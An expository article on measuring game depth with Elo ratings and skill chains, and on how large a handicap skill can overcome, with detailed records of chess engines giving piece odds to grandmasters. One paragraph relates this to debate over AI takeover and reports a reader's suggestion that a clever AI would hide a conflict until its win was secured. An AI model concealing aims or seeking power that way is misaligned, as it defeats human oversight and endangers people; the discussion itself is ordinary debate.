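# Game depth and the size of handicap that skill can overcome

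## How skill, depth and handicaps are measured

Game depth is the number of skill levels between a beginner and the best player, where players at each level reliably beat those at the level below. Tic-tac-toe is shallow, because an attentive child soon plays it as well as anyone can. Chess is deep, because a club player who wins every game against beginners will lose nearly every game against a master, and the master will do little better against the world champion. Go, the East Asian game in which two players surround territory with stones, is deeper than chess by most counts.

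A handicap is a disadvantage that the stronger player accepts at the start. In chess, the stronger player gives odds by removing some of their own pieces, so "knight odds" means starting without a knight. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins. Handicaps make lopsided games worth playing, but they also raise the question of when a better player can win from a worse start, and whether the kind of game predicts this. Many people suspect that skill can overcome a bigger disadvantage in deeper games. Testing this requires measuring skill, depth and handicaps on one scale, and chess has had a suitable one since 1960.

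### The Elo rating

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. It takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the system. Only the difference between two ratings means anything, and that difference predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is one player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

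Equal players expect 0.5. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a 400-point favorite expects to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Turning the formula around gives the rating gap that corresponds to a given score S:

D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)).

A 75% score means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 191 points (400 times the base-10 logarithm of 3). A 60% score means odds of 3 to 2, or a gap of about 70 points.

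The international chess federation, FIDE, uses slightly different numbers. Its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) contain a fixed conversion table, and an older handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula above as a close approximation to the table. The formula and the table agree well for modest rating gaps but differ more for large ones.

| Expected score | Rating gap by the formula | Rating gap in the official chess table |
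|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 72 |
| 73% | 173 | 175 |
| 75% | 191 | 193 |
| 90% | 382 | 366 |
| 99% | 798 | 677 |

The drift comes from a disagreement about how advantages combine. François Labelle gives an example in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. On the formula's logistic curve, the odds multiply, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, so A beats C 94.1% of the time. On the normal curve that Elo first proposed, the figure is 95.4%. Labelle does not know which is right, and the choice hardly matters in this example, though it matters a good deal over a gap of a thousand points or more.

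Real games also depart from the formula. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, checked it against 4.1 million games from 2013 and 2014 on Lichess, a free chess server whose ratings use the same 400-point scale. Underdogs won more often than the formula predicts. In Pav's fit, a rating point carried only about 85% of its nominal weight, so a 400-point favorite scored roughly 88% instead of 91%. Pav suggests that some underdogs may seek out strong opponents because they know their own rating is too low, but focuses mostly on another explanation, that ratings are noisy estimates of skill. An error of about 58 points in the typical rating difference would produce the effect. About 91% of the games were between players within 300 points of each other, so evidence about very large gaps is mostly indirect.

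### Skill chains and depth

If a champion beats a beginner in every game, the results show only that the gap in skill is large. In the formula, a score of 100% corresponds to an infinite rating difference (D), and the official table lists a notional 800. The gap can instead be estimated from results involving players of intermediate strength.

The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) describes the procedure, which goes back to the backgammon champion William Robertie. It starts with the best player in the world, then adds someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. This line of players is a *skill chain*, each link is a *step*, and the number of steps is the depth of the game.

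The choice of win rate is arbitrary, and writers differ. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) uses 60%. László Mérő, whose 1990 book *Ways of Thinking* is the source of several well-known figures, used 75%, according to the blog post *The New Chess World Champion*. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) uses 73% because it simplifies the algebra. A game whose players span 2,000 rating points has about 10.5 steps at 75%, but about 28 at 60%. A depth figure is therefore close to meaningless without its win rate, and a 60% count has to be divided by about 2.7 to be comparable with a 75% count.

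The choice of players matters even more. Cauwet and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd family of Go programs, each with its own number. In the opening moves, each program encodes its number in the stones it places, and the program with the higher number then resigns. Every program therefore beats all those with higher numbers, so the chain is astronomically long even though none of them can play Go. Depth makes sense only for a stated set of players who are trying to play well.

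Even among sincere players, the gap between best and worst grows as more people join, because a larger group contains more extreme talents. Jerdee and Newman avoid this by counting the levels between an *average* pair of competitors. Their measure is steadier, but it still depends on who is playing. A tournament for masters has few levels, however deep chess may be. The older count of levels from beginner to best player remains the useful one for studying handicaps, because the largest gap a game allows is what matters there, and the gap between an average pair is a poor guide to it.

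The number of steps in a game also depends on what counts as a single contest and on how much luck is involved. The blog post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* imagines "deca-chess", in which whoever wins more of ten chess games wins the match. The better player wins a match more reliably than a single game, so deca-chess has more steps than chess, though it takes no more knowledge to play. The same post describes "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin determines whether one player wins outright, the other wins outright, or they play a real game. If the three sides are equally likely, a world champion beats a complete beginner only two times in three. Coin-chess therefore has no 75% steps, even though the players are just as skilled at chess.

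A single rating also can't fully describe a player's skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that players of about equal strength can still have lopsided results against each other, because one style counters another. It also argues that these mismatches are common among weaker players and become rarer toward the top. A rating gap therefore predicts results against typical opponents, and a particular opponent may be easier or harder to beat than the gap suggests.

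### What a handicap costs

Handicaps can be measured on the same scale as skill. The *size* of a handicap, written H, is the rating advantage a player needs to score 50% while giving it. The idea is older than ratings. Labelle notes that people in the mid-19th century described a chess player's strength by the odds that player needed against a master, and calls one player "one pawn stronger" than another if the first can give up a pawn and still expect an even score.

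Some organizations now build conversions between handicaps and rating points into their systems. The Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview* treats each handicap stone as 100 rating points and ignores games with more than six stones. Chess.com's *Odds Chess* offers the weaker player about one pawn's worth of material for every 100 points of rating gap. Both are conventions for keeping games close. The actual value of a given piece or stone in rating points changes with the strength of the players, so H applies only to a particular handicap at a particular level of play.

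Once H is known, the Elo formula gives the expected score in a handicap game, with D − H in place of D. The stronger player overcomes the handicap, meaning that their expected score is more than half, when the rating gap D exceeds H.

Suppose Anna is rated 2,000 and Ben 1,400. With no handicap, the gap is 600 points and Anna expects to score 97%. If she gives Ben a head start worth 400 points at his level, the effective gap shrinks to 200 and she expects to score 76%. If the head start is worth 700 points, it outweighs her advantage in skill. She still finds better moves than Ben, but she is effectively the weaker player by 100 points and expects to score 36%.

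In a shallow game, where only 600 points (about three 75% steps) separate the beginner from the champion, no player can overcome a handicap equivalent to 800 points. Even the champion, playing a beginner, would expect to score only 24%. In a deep game that spans 2,400 points, the champion can overcome the same handicap against anyone rated more than 800 points lower, which is most players.

The hypothesis being tested is that deeper games allow larger rating gaps between players, so a stronger player can overcome larger handicaps in them.

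Half of this is true almost by definition, since a longer chain covers more rating points if the steps are the same size. The other half is an empirical claim that handicaps are not worth more rating points in deeper games, and it can be false, as it is in deca-chess. Suppose Anna gives Ben knight odds in all ten games of a match. If she scores exactly 50% in a single game, she has an even chance in the match as well. Playing ten games widens every rating gap, but it also increases the number of rating points the knight is worth. The chain is therefore longer, but the weakest player who can give Ben a knight and still have an even chance is the same as before.

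A reader of *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* gave an even starker example, a contest to see who is taller. With a good enough measuring instrument, this game has about seven billion levels, one for each person, which would make it the deepest in the world. But a half-meter box under the shorter person's feet would let them win nearly every match. The box spans an enormous number of levels because a tiny difference in height decides the result. Counting levels is therefore not enough to show how large a handicap skill can overcome. The handicap also has to be measured in levels, by watching people or machines play with it.

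### Steps below the best human, and headroom above

Most published depth figures measure the range of skill from a beginner to the human world champion, so they leave out any possible skill beyond the champion's.

*Headroom* is the gap in strength between a given player and perfect play. Perfect play never worsens the result a player can get against a flawless opponent. An adult who knows tic-tac-toe has no headroom. The headroom of a chess or Go champion is harder to determine, since nobody has a perfect player to test against.

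*The New Chess World Champion* uses only the Elo formula to put a bound on the headroom above top human play in chess. Suppose a human rated 2,800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine (a computer program that plays a board game) and loses the rest. The engine then scores 99%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, so its rating against humans cannot exceed about 3,600. If the human draws only one game in 500, the ceiling rises to about 4,000. Go players tend to express headroom as a handicap instead. In *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, gennan (2020) discusses the European Go Federation's new rating formulas and supposes that a perfect player could give a world champion three or four stones. That figure is an assumption built into a rating scale, and no one has measured it.

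A game can be deep and still have little headroom above the best human, though people often confuse the two quantities. In one invented game, twelve 75% steps separate a beginner from the human champion, and one more separates the champion from perfect play. In another, there are four steps below the champion and eight above. By the usual count the first game is three times as deep, but a perfect player could give the champion a handicap worth at most 191 points in the first game and more than 1,500 in the second. When a superhuman player faces the best human, only the headroom matters. Against a weaker player, the gap also includes the steps between that player and the champion.

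This limit is not quite strict, because perfect play guards against a flawless opponent and humans make mistakes. Exploitative play, which means choosing moves based on the mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make, may let a player recover from a worse start than perfect play would.

The same distinction matters in the debate about how much power a more capable AI could gain. An AI system that came into conflict with people might begin with far fewer resources than they have, and rely on them even for its electricity and servers. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. He argued that the details of the game hardly matter, because the amateur will lose. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, one of the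 strongest engines, and that some shortages of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome. One reader objected that a clever AI would conceal the conflict until it had already secured the win. A later comment on the essay's version on the forum LessWrong argued that the result holds only for ordinary engines, and pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, an engine trained to play without its queen.

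In terms of ratings, the dispute is about how far ratings could rise above those of the most capable human organizations, and how many points a player would lose by starting without money, hardware or allies. Both numbers are unknown.

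## Counting the levels of skill in Go, chess, checkers and backgammon

Robertie used his chain of 75% steps to compare six games. He began with chess, where ratings run from about 2,800 for the world champion down to a theoretical zero for a complete beginner. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player roughly a 75% score, so the range holds 14 steps. For the other games, he looked for a contest about as long as a tournament chess game, which takes four to five hours. He chose a 25-point match in backgammon, a best-of-five series in Scrabble, and a duel between two players in no-limit hold'em poker. Fixing the length also prevents a game from counting as deeper just because it is played ten times over, as in deca-chess.

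The Gammon Press presents the results as a rough chart, which gives Go 40 steps, chess 14, Scrabble 10, and backgammon, hold'em and checkers 8 each. Robertie calls the backgammon figure an "intelligent guess", because he had to extend the existing ratings downward to include beginners. He also warns that, of the games on the chart, he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and hold'em. The 40 for Go is therefore an outsider's estimate, and he doesn't explain how he reached it.

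Cauwet and colleagues put the idea in mathematical form. For a given set of players, they define depth as the largest number who can stand in a line where each beats the next at least 60% of the time. They add a second measure, *playing-level complexity*, which is the rating of the best available player minus the rating of the worst. If the Elo formula holds and there are players at every level, one measure follows from the other:

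depth = 1 + (playing-level complexity / 70.4), rounded down.

A 60% step is worth 70.4 points. Cauwet and colleagues add 1 because they count the players in the line, while Robertie counts the gaps between them.

| Game | Robertie (75% steps) | Cauwet and colleagues (60% steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Go, full board | 40 | at least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | at least 16 |
| Chinese chess | – | at least 14 |
| Go, 9×9 board | – | at least 14 |
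| Shogi (Japanese chess) | – | at least 11 |
| Scrabble | 10 | – |
| Checkers | 8 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | at least 4 |
| Poker | 8 (no-limit hold'em) | at least 1 |

### Checking the arithmetic

The two columns agree about Go and checkers and nearly agree about chess, which is suspicious. A 75% step is about 2.7 times as large as a 60% step, so the figures on the right should be much higher than those on the left. Robertie's chess range of 2,800 points makes 14 or 15 steps at 75%, but about 40 at 60%. (Backgammon and poker go the other way, probably because luck decides more in a short contest than in a four-hour one.)

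For chess, Cauwet and colleagues list a range of 2,300 points and a depth of 16, but their own formula gives a depth of 33 for that range. For Go on the small 9×9 board, where the ratings of computer programs span about 2,200 points, the table lists 14 and the formula gives 32. Using 75% steps doesn't reproduce the table's figures either, since it gives 13 for chess and 12 for 9×9 Go. Because the table lists every depth as a lower bound, 16 isn't strictly wrong for chess, but it isn't useful for comparing chess with Go.

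Cauwet and colleagues derived their figure for Go differently, from player ranks. These run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. On a French mailing list, S. Ravera had used European tournament data to work out how many ranks separate two players when the stronger wins 75% of games. The gap is four ranks between 20 kyu and 6 kyu, two around 1 dan, and one around 5 dan. Ravera counted 13 such steps from 20 kyu to 9 dan. Cauwet and colleagues multiplied this by 2.7 to get 35 levels at a 60% win rate, then settled on 40, partly because counting whole ranks misses the levels in between.

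They remark that this matches Robertie's 40. But Robertie's steps are 75% steps, and 40 would cover more than 7,600 rating points. Forty 60% steps cover about 2,800, the same as Robertie's range for chess.

One guess is that Robertie's number is a count of ranks, since there are 39 from 30 kyu to 9 dan. Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* cites a talk about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which the speaker equated a one-rank difference with a 75% win rate for the stronger player. If that held at every rank, Go would have about 40 steps, but Ravera's data show that the 75% figure is far off for weaker players.

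### Go and chess at the same win rate

A fair comparison needs a rating range for each game and one win rate for both. For Go, the best source is the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), which used 20 years of tournament results to bring the federation's predicted win rates into line with the observed ones. It reports that a 5-dan player beats someone one rank higher about 20% of the time, while for a 30-kyu player the chance is close to 50%. In the commission's interim formula, a player rated R₁ faces a weaker player rated R₂ with odds of winning given by

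ln(odds) = 6 × ln[(3200 − R₂) / (3200 − R₁)].

European ratings rise by 100 points per rank, which puts 20 kyu at 100 and 30 kyu at −900. Labelle places a top-grade professional at about 2,940 and thinks the best may be near 3,000. From 30 kyu to 2,900, the formula gives 6 × ln(4100/300), or about 15.7. Each step is a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1, so dividing by ln 3 (about 1.1) gives about 14 steps. The table gives the same calculation for several choices of beginner and champion, with the Go ranges converted to the Elo scale.

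| Range | Elo points | 75% steps | 60% steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 0 to 2,800 | 2,800 | 15 | 40 |
| Chess, 300 to 2,800 | 2,500 | 13 | 35 |
| Chess, 1,000 to 2,800 | 1,800 | 9 | 26 |
| Go, 20 kyu to 2,900 | 2,430 | 13 | 35 |
| Go, 30 kyu to 2,900 | 2,730 | 14 | 39 |
| Go, 30 kyu to 3,000 | 3,150 | 16 | 45 |

Go's lead shrinks from nearly threefold to a few steps at most, and even those depend on where each chain starts and stops.

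The bottom of the chess scale is especially vague. In *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*, Pratesi found only about ten ranks in chess because he put beginners at or a little below 1,000. He took the greater use of low ratings in Go as a sign that Go is more complex, but it may only show that Go organizations rate their beginners. Modern chess ratings don't settle where the scale should start. A conversion table from Lichess (2024) puts the same group of weak players at 550 on Chess.com, 1,250 on Lichess and 350 in the US federation's system, and gives no FIDE rating for them. In March 2024 FIDE also raised the ratings of everyone under 2,000, which shortened its scale with no change in the players' skill.

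The count for Go depends surprisingly little on where the beginner ranks start. In the forum thread *Revised European go ratings* (Uberdude, Pio2001 and others), gennan reports using ranks down to 40 kyu in a children's club and mentions a teacher in Berlin who goes down to 50 kyu. If the commission's formula still holds there, the twenty ranks from 50 to 30 kyu add only about two 75% steps, as many as the 100 rating points from 2,900 to 3,000 at the top. The count therefore depends most on how much stronger the best professionals are than other players, and there are few European games from which to estimate that.

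Older comparisons favored Go more strongly. In *Playing other abstract board games?*, a thread about the depth of Go, jts counted levels at a 65% win rate and got 26 for chess (the Elo formula gives 23 for the range he used) and 40 to 48 for Go. For Go, he used the European federation's old win-rate formula, which Labelle criticizes as a poor fit to the federation's own results. From 20 kyu to a rating of 2,900, the old formula gives 22 steps at a 75% win rate, and the new one gives 13. Most of Go's apparent lead arose because the old formula greatly overestimated how often weak players beat slightly weaker ones.

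Draws make the comparison less certain. They are common in strong chess and rare in Go, and they pull chess scores toward one half, so a chess player who hardly ever loses may still score below 75%. Even so, these figures change what the handicap hypothesis predicts. If Go had three times as many steps as chess, a Go champion might be expected to overcome a far larger handicap in rating points against a beginner. But both games have ranges of roughly 2,500 to 3,100 points, so the largest handicaps that human champions can overcome should be worth about the same in each.

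### Which players belong in the chain

Long chains can arise without anything worth calling skill. Cauwet and colleagues point out that a contest over who was born first or who has the largest bank account number would be very deep by their definition. In the Go forum thread, palapiku imagined a computer that assigns everyone a random number and picks winners according to the ratio of the two players' numbers. Hyperpape suggested mental multiplication of very large numbers, which does take skill and might have a wider rating range than Go or chess, but still has "something formulaic about it".

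Hyperpape replied that the count still measures something real. In chess and Go, players at each level know more or play better than those below them, and there are a great many levels. Supporting this modest claim takes some outside knowledge of the game, because nobody can tell from win rates alone whether players are winning by thinking hard or by comparing birthdays.

Palapiku also objected that equal stretches of the scale can represent very unequal amounts of learning. The stretches from 30 to 20 kyu and from 1 kyu to 9 dan each cover about ten ranks, but a beginner gets through the first quickly, while the second takes a lifetime, if it happens at all. Jts answered that chess has a similar range of blunderers at the bottom, so that range is counted for both games when they are compared. He also compared depth to the height of a mountain, which stays the same however hard the climb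 is. The newer European formula gives a better answer than either of these, because it makes the two stretches unequal. The stretch from 30 to 20 kyu contains about one and a half 75% steps, and the one from 1 kyu to 9 dan contains more than seven.

The choice of players affects the count even when they are all trying to win. Cauwet and colleagues took 15 versions of one Go program, which differed only in how many simulated games they ran before each move, from 50 to 750. In ordinary Go on a 9×9 board, the versions spanned 349 rating points, or just under two 75% steps. In Killall-Go, where Black starts with four extra stones and White wins by keeping any stones alive, the same versions spanned 1,382 points. That would make Killall-Go four times as deep as Go, but more than 400 of those points came from the gap between the versions with 500 and 550 simulations, and Cauwet and colleagues call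 the result unstable.

They also compared two ways of measuring a range of skill. One adds up the gaps between neighboring players, and the other uses only the results of the best player against the worst. Under the Elo formula, both should give the same answer, but they didn't in the experiments. Every figure for a whole game, from beginner to champion, is therefore somewhat uncertain.

### Counting in units of effort

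*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* proposes a different unit of skill, meant to remove the effects of luck and match length. In a hypothetical tournament, every match has many rounds, so that luck averages out. One player is told to play some matches half-heartedly and others as well as he can. The gap between his two performances is one unit, and the same gap for other players gives units at other levels of skill. The depth of the game is the number of these units between the worst player and the best.

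By this measure, chess, deca-chess and coin-chess are equally deep, as they should be, since the same knowledge wins all three. The measure is also intuitive, because a player can use it to learn that the champion is, say, five times as far above them as their best play is above their laziest.

The depth measure doesn't help with contests where effort makes little difference. A reader expressed it as the whole range of performance divided by the typical gap between slack and full effort. In a height contest, nobody can grow by trying harder, so the divisor is close to zero and the calculated depth is enormous. The same is true of a contest over who has spent the most on Pokémon cards. The blogger accepted the objection and suggested adding data on how people improve over time, but had no clean way to do it.

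A commenter on the post suggested measuring how quickly a program's rating rises with the computation it uses, on the theory that deeper games reward more thinking. The blogger found this sensible but still objected to working out rating gaps from win rates, citing coin-chess and poker. In *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, Browne (2018) suggests comparing win rates among programs of varying strength to study historical board games. The aim is to find games with a good *strategy ladder*, in which a beginner can see a few simple strategies at once and keeps discovering harder ones with practice. A game lacks a good ladder if it has one easy winning strategy or if all its strategies are too hard to find. Programs make these experiments repeatable, though the Killall-Go result shows how much can depend on one odd pair.

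### Range of skill

Computer scientists have also asked how long a chain can get if it can include any strategy. Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch introduced this maximum length, the *range of skill*, in 2007 while working on an algorithm for finding near-perfect strategies in games such as poker. They proved that the algorithm never needs more rounds than the range of skill, which they suggested would be small for most natural games. In *On Range of Skill* (2008), Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen showed that it is huge even for tic-tac-toe.

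A strategy here is a complete plan for playing either side. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The range of skill is the length of the longest list of strategies in which each one beats *all* those below it by an average of at least ε per game, when each pair plays two games, swapping sides in between. In a game without draws, a 75% win rate corresponds to ε = 0.5, and ε = 1 means winning every time. Even at ε = 1, the range of skill of tic-tac-toe is between 104,615 and 131,840.

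The upper limit comes from counting the ways a game can end. Hansen and colleagues remove positions where one side can no longer win. After some further simplification, 131,840 endings remain. A strategy that plays against itself always reaches the same ending. If a list had more strategies than there are endings, two of them, X and Y, would reach the same ending when each played itself. They would also reach that ending when they played each other, whichever went first. The same side would win both games, so X and Y would win one each, and neither could rank above the other.

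The lower limit comes from a list of strategies that each aim for a different numbered ending. The moves show which player has the higher number, and the player with the lower number then lets the other win. Cauwet and colleagues' absurd Go programs use the same method. In games with evenly branching move trees, the length of such a list grows doubly exponentially with the number of moves, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

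The trick also works in poker. Hansen and colleagues ignored the cards and let the players signal through their bets and raises, which gave a chain of at least 1,471 strategies in a simplified form of limit hold'em. At the much smaller margin that Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch had used, the chain has at least 294,000 strategies, yet their algorithm had finished in 298 rounds. The theoretical maximum is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a game is, even for the algorithm that inspired the idea. The theorems also don't provide a rule for excluding players who throw games away.

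### Cycles in the middle of the ladder

A ladder also requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* examines how often this fails. It first shows, again using signaling, that if each player can send n bits before the outcome is settled, the game contains 2ⁿ strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. In Go, the players can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

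People are unlikely to play like that, so the DeepMind researchers also sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including some set up to lose. They sorted the programs by a method they call Nash clustering. It first finds a mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average, and the strategies in that mixture form the top cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the search on the rest. A strategy's place in the order of clusters measures its skill, and the size of its cluster measures how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

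In the games that people actually play, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward both ends, like a spinning top. Few strategies are good enough to beat everything or bad enough to lose to everything, but there are many ways to be mediocre, and some of them happen to counter others.

Records of human games show a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used one billion Lichess games and found the most cycles at the ratings with the most players. The study connects this with how hard chess is to play, but cycles may also be easier to find where there are more players. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, also found the widest clusters in the middle of the human rating range.

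Robertie, like Cauwet and colleagues, requires only that each player in a skill chain beat the next. If the chain passes through the middle of the spinning top, it can therefore include part of a cycle, which would be wrongly counted as progress. Rock, scissors and paper, for example, form a chain of three in which each always beats the next, yet they don't differ in skill. Hansen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each strategy to beat every strategy below it. Rating ranges also avoid much of it because a rating averages over many opponents, so they are a safer basis for counting steps than a chain of players.

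Near the top of chess or Go, where the clusters are small, a single ranking describes the players fairly well. Lower down, the handicap that one club player can give another will depend partly on how their styles match up. In some games, the clusters don't shrink near the top. In Blotto, a game theory model in which two sides divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved. The best Blotto players have to mix unpredictably among more and more plans, each of which loses to some other plan.

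## Chess: engines that start without a knight, rook or queen

Chess engines have been too strong for people for more than 20 years, so organizers who want a real contest have to take pieces away from the engine. These matches directly test how large a handicap skill can overcome.

The results depend heavily on the *time control*, the thinking time each player gets. In a 15+10 game, each player gets 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Bullet games allow about a minute each, blitz games three to five minutes, rapid games roughly ten to thirty minutes, and classical games an hour or more. Titles give a rough idea of the opponents' strength. A grandmaster usually has a rating of at least 2,500, an International Master about 2,400 and a FIDE Master about 2,300.

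### Komodo's matches

Most early matches used small handicaps. In 2016, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ while giving him a pawn, a rook for a knight, or some free opening moves. Komodo also won a match against grandmaster Sergey Erenburg in which the handicaps included giving him 30 times as much thinking time, according to Copeland in *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match*. It beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 2–1 while giving him a two-pawn advantage, according to Kaufman (2020) in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"*. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who worked on Komodo and later joined the rival Leela project, and much of what follows relies on his reports.

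At first, engines could not overcome the handicap of starting without a knight. In 2008, Rybka lost all four of its knight-odds games to John Meyer, a FIDE Master. In April 2020, Komodo gave a knight to David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster rated about 2,500, and lost 5–1 in six rapid games at 15+10. According to Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, Smerdon blundered badly in the opening of the first game, then won the other five. One of those wins took more than a hundred moves, but Kaufman thought the other four were relatively easy.

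Afterwards, Kaufman concluded that Komodo needed something in return for the knight, such as an extra pawn, to have a decent chance against a grandmaster. Picado (2020) quotes him in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess.

The next version, Komodo Dragon, did somewhat better. In July 2021 it gave a knight to grandmaster Anthony Wirig in nine games at 15+10. The rules counted a draw as a win for the engine, so Dragon won the match 5–4, but by ordinary scoring Wirig won 6–3. Picado (2021), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match*, quotes Kaufman on how the results differed depending on which knight was removed. White's knights start on b1 and g1. Dragon scored 2.5 points in the five games without the g1 knight but only 0.5 in the four without the b1 knight. Kaufman says this is because White's most aggressive first move, advancing the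 king's pawn, works badly without the b1 knight. Black can trade off that pawn and bring the queen to the center, and White has no knight to chase it away.

Kaufman tried to choose grandmasters who were still playing at about the 2,500 level (*Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, Kaufman, 2022). According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters, which is a third of the points.

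### Leela takes over

Leela Chess Zero is a free engine built around a neural network. In November 2023 its developers put a version on Lichess that starts without a knight, and versions without a rook or a queen followed. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how these versions improved. For the first year they were ordinary Leela with a setting called "contempt", which suits play against weaker opponents. After that, volunteers trained networks for particular handicaps.

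The first serious test came on March 30, 2024, when Leela played without a knight against David Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated about 2,690. One aim, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024), was to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needs for even chances with an extra knight. Navara needed very little time, winning the ten-game blitz match 7–3. He won the first two games at 5+3, then shortened the time control to make the match closer. At 3+2 he won four games, drew one and lost one. He had a losing score only at 3+1, where he drew one game and lost one.

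The score was a surprise given the bot's record on Lichess. Over the previous month, it had scored 505 points in 551 blitz games without the b1 knight, according to *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024). But those opponents had an average Lichess rating of only 2,389, and Lichess ratings are generally well above FIDE ratings. They also hadn't prepared as Navara had. He played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and went into the match with five rules, including trading queens when possible and keeping the position simple.

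Within months, the specialized networks enabled Leela to beat a grandmaster who started with an extra knight. In 2024, it played 18 unofficial games at 15+10 against Lenderman, who had once lost to Komodo despite having two extra pawns. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

An official match followed in December against Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2,687. It started at a time control of 10+5, and the first player to win six games would win the match (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang*, 2024). Leela won six games, lost one and drew seven. Liang led after the four slower games, with one win and three draws, but he lost six and drew four of the ten games at 3+2.

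Other elite players fared no better at blitz. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) combines Liang's fast games with those of two Dutch grandmasters, Jorden van Foreest and Anish Giri. Against these three players, all in the world's top 50, Leela had by then won 27 games, drawn 11 and lost none.

### A classical match at knight odds

In January 2025, Joel Benjamin played the engine Leela Chess Zero in what the project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) called the first exhibition match at knight odds with a classical time control. Benjamin, a former US champion, had advised IBM on Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He was rated 2,473, down from a peak of 2,620. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost at once because its operators limited it to examining 20,000 positions per move.

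Joel Benjamin beat Leela 4½–3½ at knight odds, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's account of the match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day the operators raised Leela's limit to 30,000 positions per move, or about a second and a half, and Leela then won one game and drew four. Kaufman thought the improvement might be a coincidence. Leela drew the last game from a lost endgame.

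A grandmaster weaker than Liang had therefore beaten a similar program by taking more time over his moves. But he won by only one point over eight games, a much smaller margin than Smerdon's 5–1 win at a faster time control.

### Caruana, Nakamura and the missing queen

The day after Benjamin's match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games at 3+2 with an extra knight. He lost 8½–½.

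Nakamura, who was rated about 2,800, played Leela at three different handicaps in 2025. He drew a bullet match in which Leela started without its queen. In May he took knight odds in 16 blitz games at 3+2 and lost 14–2, with one win, two draws and thirteen losses. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura had planned to play only three games but wanted to continue until he won a second one, and never did. He also talked to viewers throughout, though he regularly wins online tournaments that way. His 12.5% score was good compared with that of other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any.

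Kaufman then suggested that rook odds would be about right for Nakamura at this speed. Nakamura tried them at the end of June, again at 3+2, and lost 9½–4½, with two wins, five draws and seven losses, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Leela ran on a better graphics card than in May, but Kaufman doubted that this had helped much.

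Nakamura's best result therefore came with the largest advantage, even though those games were the fastest. Slightly weaker players did badly even with an extra queen. From November 2024 to late January 2025, Leela played one-minute games without its queen against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3,000, winning 338, drawing 50 and losing 58. In July 2025 it beat Jaan Ehlvest 3–1 at queen odds in 3+0 blitz. Ehlvest, once fifth in the world, was 63 and still rated 2,532. Kaufman reported that Ehlvest lost no games on time but moved faster than he needed to, and that Ehlvest mostly blamed his loss on this (quoted in Restrepo, 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*).

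### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The best evidence at classical speed comes from an event at the Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025. Nineteen players played the Leela bots at 90+30. They sat at real boards, entered their moves online, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. The organizers wanted them to play seriously and to have no chance to cheat. Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

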